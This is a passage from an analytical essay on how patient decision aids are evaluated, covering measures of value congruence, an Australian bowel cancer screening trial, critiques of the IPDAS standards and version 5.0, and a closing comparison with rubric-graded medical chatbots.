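These coefficients are invented for the example. The woman's ratings give log-odds of −1 + 4.5 − 2.4 = 1.1, or a probability of surgery of about 75%. The model therefore predicts surgery, but she did not have it, so her choice counts as incongruent.

The composite measure gives a third answer:

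| Definition | What researchers compare or check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Preferred treatment and treatment received | Congruent |
| Values | Treatment predicted from her ratings and treatment received | Not congruent |
| Composite without a match | Knowledge, feeling clear about values, and a definite preference | Informed choice, whichever treatment she has |

The stated preference seems the better guide here. The woman's choice makes sense given her husband's needs, which the regression omitted only because nobody asked her to rate them. With one more question, the same method might have predicted her choice.

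The stated preference would be the worse guide if she had turned down surgery because she mistakenly thought recovery would take two years. If none of the five questions covered recovery, she would still count as well informed and congruent. An aid that exaggerated the recovery time could produce this result in many patients at once. Their preferences and treatments would both move away from surgery, so the measured match between them would stay high. Comparing treatment with their ratings of pain relief might reveal the problem.

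The result can also depend on the date of the assessment. If the woman wanted surgery and had an operation booked for the seventh month, she would fail under the first two definitions and pass under the third.

### How trials measure and report congruence

Only 13 of the 86 trials in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* measured congruence. Six used the composite measure, in forms that varied from trial to trial, and the other seven used other methods. Two calculated the share of patients whose treatment matched their stated preference. Two others used regression to see how far patients' values explained their choices. Another compared the average level of a single value, concern about dying of prostate cancer, between men who had screening and men who did not.

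A percentage of matches is calculated by classifying each patient's choice as matching their values or not, while a regression can show how closely values and choices are related across a whole group. Converting both to one scale would require assumptions about how close a fit should count as a match.

In *Are We Improving?*, Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021) checked 49 newer trials from the 2014 and 2017 Cochrane reviews. Thirty-six measured knowledge, but only 12 measured congruence. Seven of those 12 trial reports cited no existing instrument for congruence, so researchers had apparently created or adapted the measure for the trial. Only one report gave information on its measure's reliability, and only one on its validity. None reported whether the measure could detect a change that would matter to patients or clinicians.

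Trenaman and colleagues used a lenient standard for these counts, giving credit when a trial report merely cited an earlier paper on reliability. But the review assessed reporting, and a measure can be good even when the trial report includes no evidence for it. Some developers may have published their tests elsewhere.

Any test of whether IPDAS scores predict congruence would face all of these problems. Even if the aids in all 21 trials that the 2024 Cochrane review pooled for this outcome were scored, and every trial measured congruence in the same way, a test that held baseline differences constant would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Differences in how trials define congruence would lower that chance further. Researchers couldn't estimate by how much, because the calculation requires the reliability of the measure, which hardly any trials report.

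A shared questionnaire would help more than additional trials. By 2013 Sepucha and her colleagues had published tests of decision quality instruments for decisions about arthritis of the hip or knee, a herniated disc, and breast cancer surgery. If trials of different aids for one of these decisions used the same instrument, threshold, and follow-up time, researchers could at least compare the results without having to decide what counted as a good match in each trial.

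## A bowel cancer screening aid and the question of balance

A decision aid that leaves people better informed may still have informed them unevenly. In 2008 an Australian team tested an aid on bowel cancer screening. People who used it knew more than people who read a standard booklet, but they were slightly less keen on screening and less likely to have the test. They may have learned how few people benefit from screening, or the aid may have made the drawbacks of screening look too important. The trial results and the text of the aid fit both explanations. To decide between them, researchers would have to measure whether readers' mistakes tended to favour screening or count against it. Most studies that assessed balance instead asked readers whether the aid seemed balanced.

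### The trial

The screening test checks a stool sample for hidden blood, which can be a sign of cancer. People take the sample at home and post it to a laboratory. If the laboratory finds blood, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera (a colonoscopy), and usually finds no cancer. Screening prevents some deaths from bowel cancer, but the test misses some cancers.

In *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, Smith, Trevena and colleagues (2010) recruited 572 adults aged 55 to 64 from disadvantaged areas of New South Wales. None had more than a basic school or trade certificate. The team posted everyone a test kit and randomly assigned 384 people to receive the decision aid, a 33-page booklet with a DVD, and the other 188 to receive the national screening programme's 20-page booklet. About half the aid group also got a list of questions for their doctor,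 but only one person used it.

The aid used diagrams of 1,000 ovals to show how many people die of bowel cancer over ten years with and without screening, how many have a false alarm, and how many have a cancer that the test misses. It also had a worksheet to help readers clarify their values. The standard booklet had no worksheet and gave the benefit as a relative risk, saying that a test every two years can reduce the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third". Smith and colleagues designed the aid to meet the IPDAS criteria, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether aids that meet them are more effective.

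Two weeks later, 530 participants completed a telephone interview, and laboratory records showed who had done the test within three months. Participants had made an informed choice if they scored at least 6 out of 12 for knowledge and either had a positive attitude and completed the test or had a negative attitude and did not.

| Outcome | Decision aid | Standard booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual knowledge (out of 4) | 3.57 | 3.53 |
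| Numerical knowledge (out of 8) | 2.93 | 0.58 |
| Passed the knowledge test | 56% | 19% |
| Attitude to the test (6 to 30, higher is more positive) | 26.4 | 27.3 |
| Positive attitude (27 or more) | 51% | 65% |
| Informed choice | 34% | 12% |
| Completed the test | 59% | 75% |

The difference in informed choice was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 29), and the difference in uptake was 16 points (8 to 24).

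### Where the gain in informed choice came from

The aid's whole advantage in knowledge came from the numerical questions. Both groups averaged about 3.5 out of 4 on the conceptual questions, such as whether the test can miss a cancer. Someone with full marks on these still needed two marks on the numerical questions to pass, and the standard group averaged 0.58 on those.

In the BMJ's online responses to *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (2010), Paul Hewitson objected that ordinary people in the trial had to know numbers as well as experts do. Smith's team replied that rough answers earned marks, and that raising the pass mark to 9 left the difference in informed choice at about 20 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact pass mark. But a higher pass mark requires even more numerical knowledge, so the reanalysis doesn't address Hewitson's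 objection to requiring it.

Hewitson also criticised the cutoff for attitudes, which the team had set at the median of the sample. Someone who gave the most positive answer to two of the six questions and the next most positive to the other four would score 26 out of 30 and count as having a negative attitude. The team tried a different rule, which counted an attitude as positive only if every answer scored 4 or 5 out of 5. By this rule, 39% of the aid group and 16% of the standard group had made an informed choice, nearly the same difference as before.

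The aid did not improve the match between attitudes and behaviour. According to the published counts, the two matched for 59% of the aid group and 63% of the standard group, where about 50% and 58% would have matched by chance. The gain in informed choice thus came from knowledge of the numbers.

Even the modest match is hard to interpret because 232 of the 341 people who did the test had already done it when interviewers asked about their attitudes. Some of them may have described attitudes that fitted what they had done.

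### Two explanations for the lower uptake

Smith and colleagues think uptake fell because people learned how small the benefit is for each person. Suppose 6 in 1,000 people would die of bowel cancer over ten years without screening, and screening reduces this by a third, preventing 2 deaths per 1,000 people. "One third" and "2 in 1,000" describe the same benefit, but "one third" sounds much larger to someone who doesn't know how rare these deaths are. If this explanation is right, the standard booklet made the benefit seem larger than it is, and the aid corrected that impression.

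People are less likely to have first learned of the harms from the aid, because both groups knew that false alarms and missed cancers happen. In *Factors Associated with Informed Decisions and Participation in Bowel Cancer Screening*, Simpson, Trevena and colleagues (2014) analysed the same trial and found that people who knew this were more likely to do the test. People may still have learned from the aid how common false alarms are.

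The other explanation is that the aid biased its readers against screening. In *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, a BMJ editorial published with the trial, Bekker (2010) suggested that aids may give so much space to risks that readers see them as more important than preventing the disease. She also thought that the effort of reasoning about the decision might be enough to put people off a test that many find distasteful. That effort could have this effect even if the aid were balanced and everyone understood it.

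Bekker disagreed with Smith and colleagues about the goal as well. Because the stool test reduces deaths from bowel cancer, she argued that information about it should explain the risks and benefits clearly but also encourage people to take part, which she called informed uptake. Smith and colleagues considered informed choice a goal in itself, in line with guidance from the UK's General Medical Council. They would still disagree if every reader had understood the aid perfectly, because Bekker would see the lower uptake as a drawback. Smith's team answered Hewitson, but a limited search found no reply from them to Bekker.

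This disagreement affects what the trial suggests about IPDAS. The aid would almost certainly score higher than the standard booklet, because it gives event rates and helps readers work out what matters to them. It led to more knowledge and lower screening uptake than the booklet did, and the lower uptake counts against IPDAS as a predictor of whether aids work only if the aim is to increase uptake.

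### Uptake by knowledge and attitude

If the numbers put people off, one might expect those who learned more to be less likely to do the test. The counts that Smith and colleagues published allow a rough check:

| Participants | Uptake with the aid | Uptake with the standard booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the knowledge test | 62% of 200 | 84% of 32 |
| Failed the knowledge test | 56% of 157 | 74% of 140 |
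| Positive attitude | 68% of 182 | 79% of 112 |
| Less positive attitude | 50% of 175 | 68% of 60 |

In the aid group, people who passed the knowledge test were at least as likely to do the stool test as people who failed, though the interval for the difference was −5 to 16 percentage points. Even among people who failed, uptake was 18 points lower with the aid than with the standard booklet. Both results seem to count against the idea that knowledge lowered uptake.

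These comparisons are weak evidence, however. People who passed the knowledge test may care more about their health and have been more willing to have screening anyway. People who failed may still have learned that the benefit is small. Randomisation also no longer ensures that the groups are comparable, because people who failed despite having the aid may differ from people who failed without it.

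The change in attitudes also explains little of the lower uptake. If the aid had only moved people from the positive to the less positive group, without changing uptake within each group, total uptake would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 16. Simpson and colleagues likewise found that receiving the standard booklet predicted uptake independently of attitudes. The aid therefore seems to have influenced behaviour in some way that the attitude score did not measure, perhaps through its emphasis on risks, the effort of deciding, or a better sense of the numbers.

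### Why reading the aid cannot settle the question

Balanced presentation is easy to confuse with balanced understanding. Presentation is balanced when the text shows options, benefits and harms in comparable detail and form. Readers have a balanced understanding when they accurately grasp the benefits and harms of each option, without being biased by the presentation.

*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013), the IPDAS review of the subject, defines balance as complete and unbiased presentation that "enables individuals to process this information without bias". A rater who has only the text can check whether the information is complete, but not how people process it.

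A rater could count the pages that Smith's aid gives to harms, as Bekker's criticism might suggest, but the count wouldn't show what readers concluded. Some of the imbalance may also be justified, as with the breast cancer aids that gave one treatment more space.

A constructed example shows how the two properties can come apart. The figures are invented, and each option gets the same space:

| Out of 1,000 people over ten years | Stool test every two years | No screening |
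|---|---|---|
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 4 | 6 |
| False positives | 200 | 0 |
| Serious complications of follow-up after screening | 1 | 0 |

The table uses the same denominator and time period throughout, so a rater could reasonably give it high marks. Three readers might still misjudge screening:

- One reads the first row and stops. He remembers that screening prevents deaths but has no idea that 200 people get a false alarm. If the rows were in the opposite order, he might remember only the complications.
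- Another thinks a "false positive" means that doctors wrongly treated someone for cancer. In fact these 200 people had a positive stool test and then a colonoscopy that found no cancer.
- A third has always heard that early detection saves lives. She assumes that a difference of only 2 deaths must be a misprint and continues to believe that screening saves far more.

Some people reacted to the real aid in a similar way. *Informed choice in bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Kearney and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 21 people who had used it. Some read the figures carefully and used them to justify their decision. Others dismissed the figures because they distrusted them or lacked confidence with numbers. People's earlier beliefs about screening also affected how they interpreted the information.

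An uneven text could also produce a balanced understanding. If most readers start out overestimating the benefit, giving extra space to its true size might bring them closer to the evidence than equal space would. Abhyankar and colleagues describe a debate about whether aids should do this. Critics want aids to stay neutral and help readers consider every option. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions in a separate section and calling material meant to increase uptake a "health promotion tool".

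### Asking readers whether an aid seems balanced

Abhyankar and colleagues searched for studies published up to October 2011 and checked all 86 trials in that year's Cochrane review. They found 40 relevant articles, of which only 11 reported assessing balance. Ten of these had at least ten respondents, and all ten relied on users' opinions. The share of users who called the aid balanced ranged from 16% to 96%.

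The review's supplementary table, *Summary of Patient Decision Aid Studies*, shows that the studies measured balance in different ways. Several used a five-point scale from clearly slanted towards one option to clearly slanted towards the other, with "completely balanced" in the middle. One asked women with ovarian cancer whether they agreed that the aid emphasised benefits and downsides equally. Two asked patients with prostate cancer whether the information was "structured and balanced", which combines two questions. A figure such as 90% may therefore not be comparable across studies.

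Six of the ten aids displayed the options side by side, and between 71% and 96% of users rated these as balanced. The shares for the other four ranged from 16% to 57%. This is a large gap, but the aids covered different decisions and no study had randomised people to one layout or the other. For two of the four aids with low ratings, the reviewers were also unsure whether there was a side-by-side display. (The 57% should probably be 49%, since the supplementary table gives 57 people out of 117.)

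A better test comes from a study in the supplementary table that compared two versions of a video about colon cancer screening. Only one version explicitly discussed the option of having no screening. Leaving out an option is a clear failure of balance, yet 16% of viewers rated each version as neither for nor against screening. The equal ratings suggest that viewers may not notice when an option is missing, although the study had only 106 participants and could have missed a moderate difference.

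Smith's trial gives another reason to doubt such ratings. Among people given the aid, 48% thought it was balanced, compared with 41% of those given the standard booklet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their reply to Hewitson, the team added that 52% of the aid group and 59% of the standard group thought the information encouraged screening. Nobody in either group thought it discouraged screening, although uptake was 16 percentage points lower with the aid. The team suggested that people thought the information encouraged screening partly because a test kit came with the booklet, and partly because they expect health information to favour screening.

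People judge balance against what they already believe. Someone who thinks screening prevents 50 deaths per 1,000 people may find an accurate booklet slanted against it. A reader with no prior view has nothing to compare the booklet with, so cannot tell if it leaves out a harm. A high rating shows that readers trust the material and do not feel pushed, but not that they understood the options accurately.

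There is some evidence that layout affects understanding. Abhyankar and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that people understand probabilities better when figures appear side by side than one after another. They also cite a randomised trial by Ubel and colleagues to support the claim that non-neutral presentation can distort people's knowledge, risk perceptions and preferences. But they consider it unclear whether side-by-side displays help people process information without bias. Smith's aid put the risks on separate pages, in a mixture of two-colour and multicolour diagrams, so readers had to remember one figure while they looked at the next.

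Stacey and Volk report that, for the 2021 evidence update, the IPDAS Collaboration merged balance with information about options, benefits and harms. This is reasonable for judging a text, since an aid that omits a harm is both incomplete and unbalanced, but it doesn't remove the need to measure readers' understanding separately.

### Measurements that could decide

An ordinary knowledge score counts correct answers, so it can't show which way the mistakes lean. A simple alternative is to ask readers how many people benefit and how many are harmed, and then compare their errors:

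tilt = ln(believed benefit / true benefit) − ln(believed harm / true harm).

A positive number means that the reader's mistakes favour screening, and a negative number means that they count against it. In the invented table, the true benefit is 2 deaths prevented and the main harm is 200 false positives:

| Believed deaths prevented | Believed false positives | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0 |
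| 20 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 400 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 |

The readers in the second and third rows each got one answer right, so a knowledge test would give them the same score even though their errors have opposite effects. The reader in the last row has no tilt but is wrong about both numbers, so researchers would have to report the size of the errors as well as the tilt. They would also have to repeat the calculation for other harms and handle answers of zero separately, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

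This measure could test much of the disagreement about Smith's trial. If people who used the aid had roughly accurate beliefs, and people who read the standard booklet greatly overestimated the benefit, that would support the view that the aid corrected a false impression. If users of the aid overestimated the harms or underestimated the benefit, that would support Bekker's concern. The published scores don't show the direction of the errors, but the team's records might, because the interviewers asked for approximate numbers. The dataset is listed as available on request.

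Accurate beliefs would not rule out an effect of emphasis. A reader could know both numbers and still give false alarms too much weight because she had just read several pages about them. To test this, researchers could randomise people to versions of the aid that contain the same facts but differ in the order of the sections or the space given to harms. If uptake differed but beliefs were equally accurate, the presentation itself would have influenced choices. Another group could receive the standard booklet with "one third" replaced by the number of deaths prevented per 1,000 people, to show how much that phrase raises uptake.

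By a standard calculation, such a trial would need about 570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in uptake between 59% and 67%, which is half the gap in the Australian trial.

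## The dispute over IPDAS as a measure of quality

Critics of IPDAS argue that its criteria were chosen by vote, that little evidence links many of them to better decisions, and that they reflect one view of what a decision aid should do. The best reply is that standards protect patients from misleading aids and ensure that patients get the information they are owed. This argument can justify a minimum standard, but not ranking the aids that meet it. The newest version, IPDAS 5.0, still selects its criteria by vote and does not weight them by their effect on patients.

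### Whether a checklist can harm an aid

In 2010, the year she wrote the BMJ editorial on the bowel cancer trial, Bekker published a critique of IPDAS, *The loss of reason in patient decision aid research*. She argued that using the checklist as a gold standard was premature and might harm the design of decision aids.

A developer gains marks by adding a feature, even if it makes the aid harder to follow. For example, one IPDAS criterion is that an aid presents probabilities in both positive and negative terms, such as survival and death rates. An aid that reports "92 in 100 survive" would then also report "8 in 100 die", and would do the same for every option and outcome. The collaboration's own background report for the 2005 vote warned that using both could overload readers, according to McDonald's 2008 working paper, *Criteria for Evaluating the Quality of Decision Aids*, but the criterion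 did not include this warning.

A checklist might also distract developers from the harder question of how people will reason with the material. Elwyn, Stiel and colleagues (2011) observed in *The design of patient decision support interventions* that few aids make explicit use of theory. Elwyn had helped lead the work on IPDAS, so this was a concession from inside the collaboration. The observation does not show that the checklist caused this neglect, since developers may have neglected theory before the checklist existed.

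Defenders of IPDAS can reply that many aids were poor before standards existed, and that a checklist can reveal serious gaps in time to fix them. *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making* describes a guide for older people choosing where to receive care. Its developers checked two prototypes and the final version against the 12 minimum criteria for treatment aids. The prototypes did not describe the benefits and harms of each option, but the final version did. The developers might have noticed this omission anyway, but a checklist makes it hard to overlook.

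Both effects are plausible, and a trial could measure their net effect. Researchers would take an existing aid, revise it only to meet more IPDAS criteria, and randomise patients to the old or the new version. If patients understood the revised version less well, Bekker's concern would be justified for that aid. DECIDE-OA can't provide this evidence because its two aids had equal IPDAS results.

### One criterion traced to its evidence

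In *Assessing the conceptual clarity and evidence base of quality criteria/standards*, McDonald, Charles and Gafni (2011) examined the criteria on probabilities and found that some central concepts had no definition and that both the evidence and the theory had gaps. McDonald's more detailed working paper tests whether each criterion has a clear purpose, terms with definitions and measures, and theory or evidence to explain how it helps patients.

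One IPDAS criterion is that an aid describes the uncertainty around its probabilities, for example with a range or a phrase such as "our best guess is". Readers have to infer the criterion's purpose from that of the whole domain, which is to help patients understand the possible benefits and harms and how likely they are. That understanding is supposed to help patients make decisions that fit their informed values.

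McDonald points out that the background report used "uncertainty" to mean two different things. Researchers may be unsure of the true rate, so that a treatment might help anywhere from 3 to 9 patients in 100. But even if they knew the rate was exactly 6 in 100, no patient could know whether she would be one of the six. A range expresses only the first kind, so an aid could meet the criterion and still leave a patient thinking that better research would tell her what will happen to her.

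The report also offered no way to measure whether patients had understood either kind. It cited two articles to support the criterion, a non-systematic review of how to communicate risk and a discussion of how to explain the benefits of cholesterol drugs. Both articles discuss ways to express uncertainty, but neither tested whether doing so helps patients.

McDonald argues that none of the theories the background report cited for the domain as a whole explains why the criteria would improve understanding. The report cited expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, and later theories developed because people often don't behave that way. According to two of these later theories, people react more to the possibility of an outcome than to its exact probability.

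Of the 13 criteria proposed for this domain, McDonald found possible experimental support only for using the same denominator when comparing options. In the supporting study, 207 people rated the likelihood of various events on several scales, and a "1 in X" scale performed worst. Even this evidence is indirect, because people used the scale to state their own estimates, not to read someone else's.

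Some of McDonald's other objections are weaker. She asks how numbers can improve understanding when the underlying estimates are very uncertain. But a patient who knows that a risk is between 3 and 9 in 100 is better informed than one told only that it is "low". She also questions the trials in which adding probabilities gave patients more realistic expectations, because patients may have recalled the figures without understanding how they applied to their own situation. This does limit what those trials show, though a patient who can't recall a figure will struggle to use it.

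The best reply to the analysis as a whole is that it examines the documents behind a 2005 vote. The collaboration has updated its evidence reviews twice since then, and a criterion can be right even if the panel cited poor evidence for it. The criterion on uncertainty can also be justified without test results, because an aid that presents a rough estimate as exact misinforms its readers.

Later changes to IPDAS nevertheless fit parts of McDonald's critique. IPDAS 5.0 no longer treats the criterion on uncertainty as essential. It also removes the criterion on letting patients select how they view the probabilities, which McDonald had found was not discussed in the background report. The collaboration's policy brief does not explain either change, so it does not show whether her analysis influenced them.

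### Whose idea of quality

Better evidence would not fully answer the critique that Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput published in 2020 in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*. They argue that IPDASi is a formative measure, meaning that its items define what it measures. Two quality indexes with different items therefore measure different things, whereas two thermometers that disagree can't both be right about the temperature. Someone has to choose the items and their weights, and these choices depend on what that person thinks an aid is for.

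To show how much the choice matters, Dowie and colleagues used another team's ratings of 23 aids on breast cancer screening. They replaced the full list with five items:

- The aid lets users compare the positive and negative features of the options.
- It gives the probabilities of the outcomes.
- It asks patients which features matter most to them.
- It describes how the developers selected or synthesised the research.
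- The developers tested it with patients who were facing the decision.

Scores on these five items had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on all 47, which is inflated because the five are among the 47. Their correlation with scores on the certification items, which include none of the five in version 4.0, was only 0.66.

The two standards also gave different results for particular aids. Dowie and colleagues would certify only three of the 23. One aid met their standard but failed IPDAS's because it had no update policy and did not explain what happens after a normal result. They would reject another because it did not adequately describe how its developers had selected the evidence.

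They also object to something that IPDAS leaves out. They want aids to calculate which option best fits a patient's own priorities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a knee operation gives a patient an 85% chance of good pain relief and that she has a 30% chance without it. If she gives pain relief a weight of 0.7 and avoiding an operation a weight of 0.3, the options score as follows:

surgery = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.60

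no surgery = 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

With equal weights, the scores would be about 0.43 and 0.65, and the aid would favour no surgery. IPDAS gives no credit for this calculation. A rater might even mark the aid down for steering patients, although the result comes from the patient's own weights. Dowie and colleagues suggest that omitting the calculation serves clinicians, who then don't have to deal with patients arriving with a numerical answer. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and developers could have other reasons for omitting the calculation. The arthritis patient described earlier, who put off surgery because she had to look after her husband, would get a misleading score if the aid did not ask about him.

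Dowie and colleagues do not claim that their own list is neutral. They accept that the collaboration's long process gives IPDAS credibility. They object only to treating IPDAS as the gold standard or rejecting an aid solely because it does not meet the IPDAS criteria.

A defender of IPDAS could reply that a standard agreed by patients, clinicians, researchers and policy makers is less likely to reflect one group's interests than a list chosen by three authors. Even if the choice of items depends on values, some choices can be better than others. If people agree on an outcome, such as how accurately patients understand the harms, researchers can test which list predicts it better. Dowie and colleagues did not do this, and a correlation of 0.66 between two lists cannot show which one predicts the outcome better.

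But people would first have to agree on the outcome, and Bekker and Smith's team disagreed about it for bowel screening. Even if a checklist predicted informed choice perfectly, people could still dispute whether informed choice is the right aim. Dowie and colleagues are therefore right that a quality score involves a value judgement, but they do not establish whether the score is useful to people who share that judgement.

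### What a standard can cost

A later commentary in *Medical Decision Making*, which also published the collaboration's 2021 evidence update, argues that standards need evidence of net benefit and may lower quality without it. A standard can help by keeping out misleading aids, but it can also keep out useful ones and take developers' time away from other work.

An invented example shows what net benefit requires. Suppose there are 100 aids, of which 10 mislead patients and 90 help them. A standard excludes 8 of the misleading aids and 30 of the helpful ones. The share of misleading aids falls from 10% to about 3% (2 of the remaining 62), which looks like a success. Let h be the harm that a misleading aid does, and b the benefit of a helpful one. Ignoring the cost of compliance, the standard does more good than harm only if

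8h > 30b, or h > 3.75b.

A misleading aid would have to do almost four times as much harm as a helpful aid does good. This might well be true if the misleading aid led people into unnecessary surgery, but the claim would need evidence. The proposed pass mark could realistically exclude useful aids, because most of the 27 tested aids that missed it had evidence of improving knowledge.

The collaboration's defenders can reasonably reply that many exclusions need not last, since a developer can add a funding statement or a publication date in an afternoon. If all 30 helpful aids were corrected this way, the only loss would be the developers' time. Criteria that take more work, such as involving patients in the design, are harder to justify, especially if a small team gives up and patients end up with no aid at all.

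### What the collaboration defends

The collaboration set out to help people tell which of the many aids were reliable, which Volk and colleagues explain was not easy. According to Stacey and Volk, there was also evidence that aids could change what patients chose. For example, fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations for herniated discs when they knew about alternatives to surgery. A biased aid could presumably change choices too, so the collaboration had good reason to worry about bias before anyone had tested each criterion.

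Its criteria have different justifications, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Reason for a criterion | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are owed the information | Who paid for the aid | A good argument that patients have no claim to it |
| Without it, patients may be misled | Balanced presentation of benefits and harms | Evidence that patients who use aids without it are no more often misled |
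| It makes an acceptable aid better | Numbers instead of words for probabilities | Trials that add it to an aid and find no worthwhile gain |

Trials are a poor test of the IPDAS criterion on update policies. Researchers usually test an aid while it is fairly new, so a trial can't show whether a policy will stop it from misleading patients five years later. The criterion would probably be only weakly linked to trial results even if update policies kept aids accurate. Researchers could instead check whether older aids with a policy contain fewer outdated facts than older aids without one.

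These arguments are convincing for a minimum standard that every aid has to meet, like the certification criteria of version 4.0. Doing well on one of these criteria can't compensate for failing another, so an excellent section on probabilities can't make up for hiding the harms of an option. Dowie and colleagues agree with IPDAS on this point, and they separate items that an aid must meet from items where a high mark can offset a low one.

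Ranking aids by score assumes more than setting a minimum standard does, because it treats an aid with 80 points as better than one with 60. If "better" means that patients learn more or choose more in line with their values, ranking requires evidence that higher scores go with those results. A minimum standard can be useful as a safeguard even if they don't.

Reviews that support individual components don't show how much weight each one deserves, or whether the benefits of 20 features add up when readers have limited attention. The direct test of one domain, probabilities, was inconclusive once baseline knowledge was taken into account.

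The IPDAS minimum standards have not been shown to work either. Stacey and Volk report that, when the collaboration set them, it asked voters whether leaving out a criterion would create a risk of harmful bias. That is a factual question about what happens to patients, but the voters answered it by judgement. Stacey and Volk also state that evidence continues to support the minimal criteria. Even if each criterion is reasonable, that does not show that aids that fail the standards mislead more people than aids that meet them. Most trials measure knowledge with questions that could miss such harm.

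Failing also has larger consequences than it did in 2006. Washington State began certifying aids in 2016, and clinicians who use certified aids there have stronger legal protection. Norway's health department uses the criteria to decide which aids to publish on its national platform. An aid that fails because a document is missing may therefore reach fewer patients, even if it helps those who see it understand their options well.

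People also use the minimum criteria as a scale. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* scored 51 aids on the seven essential criteria of version 5.0 and reports a mean of 5.8. Twenty-four aids met all seven, and a third lacked an update policy, the most commonly missing item. The mean fairly summarizes how many criteria the aids met, but an aid that scores six isn't necessarily better for patients than one that scores five.

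### What IPDAS 5.0 changes

In *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) set out the new criteria in a policy brief. The proposals drew on the 2024 Cochrane review and the 2021 evidence updates, and 202 people from 26 countries then voted on them in two rounds. A change needed 66% of voters in each of four groups to agree that it was important. An essential criterion also needed 66% agreement that it reduces the risk of harmful bias.

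The new version keeps three levels but renames two of them. Certification criteria are now "essential", and quality criteria are "enhancing". The most relevant changes are these:

| Subject | Version 4.0 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best available evidence | Not required for certification | Essential |
| How potential users took part in development | Not required for certification | Essential |
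| Uncertainty around probabilities | Certification | Enhancing |
| Balance | Equal detail, with similar fonts, order and statistics | A balanced manner, for example neutral, unbiased, non-directive and complete |
| Asking patients what matters to them | Quality | Qualifying, unless the aid describes what the outcomes are like to live with |
| Evidence that the aid helps patients | Quality | Enhancing |

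The new wording of the balance criterion is closer to what patients need, because an aid can describe options in equal detail and still mislead. It also requires more judgment from raters, since comparing two font sizes is easier than deciding whether a text is neutral. In the brain and heart review, 96% of aids met this criterion, so it did little to distinguish between them.

The change on user involvement comes closest to matching evidence on outcomes, because the network meta-analysis described earlier linked patient involvement to larger gains in knowledge. But the brief does not cite that result, and the criterion requires only a description of the involvement, without setting a standard for it. In the brain and heart review, 84% of the aids met the criterion, although their descriptions of the patients involved were vague.

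According to the brief, evidence influenced the proposals and votes decided the result. The brief reports no rule for selecting criteria by the size of their effect on patients, and no weights based on outcomes. An aid for a treatment decision can meet all 14 qualifying and essential criteria even if no one has tested whether it improves knowledge or helps patients choose according to their values. It can also meet them without giving any probabilities, although adding probabilities is one of the features with the best experimental support.

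The brief also does not confine IPDAS to setting a minimum standard. Stacey and colleagues say that policy makers and patients can use version 5.0 to determine whether an aid "is of high quality". That judgement would have to rest mostly on the enhancing criteria, and there are now many more of these. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid*, an account of how developers revised one aid, reports 46 enhancing criteria for a treatment decision. With the 14 other criteria, the total is 60, compared with 35 in version 4.0.

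Turning the 46 enhancing criteria into a score requires choosing weights. Twelve of the criteria concern development, and only one concerns an explicit exercise on values. That exercise would make up about 2% of the score if every criterion counted equally, but 11% if each of the nine domains did. Dowie and colleagues describe this kind of choice, and the brief gives no basis for making it.

Researchers could use outcome data to weight the IPDAS criteria, but the weights would depend on the outcome they chose. Based on the network meta-analysis, weights derived from knowledge would favour user involvement over probabilities by about 1.7 to 1, while those derived from accurate risk perception would give probabilities almost no weight. These estimates are too indirect to set actual weights, but they show that even an evidence-based score requires a decision about which outcomes matter.

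Scores may also do little to distinguish new aids from one another. The developers of the PTSD aid had nearly finished it when version 5.0 appeared, and they made a few final edits to meet its criteria. The aid then met all 14 qualifying and essential criteria and 41 of the 46 enhancing ones. The developers judged the other five not applicable.

Although the full account of version 5.0 appeared in 2026, some developers still plan to use version 4.0. *The development of a Patient Decision Aid and Patient Concerns Inventory*, a protocol for an aid on recurrent head and neck cancer, sets out a plan to assess a prototype with version 4.0 in a stage that runs from August 2027 to January 2028. The same aid can pass one version and fail the other, because only version 4.0 requires it to mention uncertainty and only version 5.0 requires it to describe how users took part.

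## AI systems that satisfy written criteria and the people who use them

Many people now ask chatbots the kind of medical questions that decision aids answer, and developers grade the chatbots' replies against written criteria, much as raters grade aids. In a 2026 trial led by the University of Oxford, chatbots that could name almost every condition when tested alone did not help members of the public make better decisions than their usual sources did. The chatbots' high scores therefore greatly overstated how much users gained. The trial was not designed to show whether people do better with higher-scoring chatbots than with lower-scoring ones, so that question remains open, as it does for decision aids.

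Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (June 2026) found that 34% of US adults used chatbots for health. Twenty-two percent used them to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all users found the information at least somewhat helpful, but we can infer little from this about what they understood. Readers' judgments of the bowel cancer booklets were an equally poor guide to whether the booklets were balanced.

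### How a rubric grades an answer

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text. Researchers first tested the models' medical knowledge with exam questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to what a patient would see. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of free-text answers, including answers in conversations of several turns, using rubrics (lists of criteria) that physicians wrote.

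In a simple rubric, each criterion is worth some points, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining why and 2 for using plain language. A plainly worded answer that gives the advice but doesn't explain it scores 7 out of 10.

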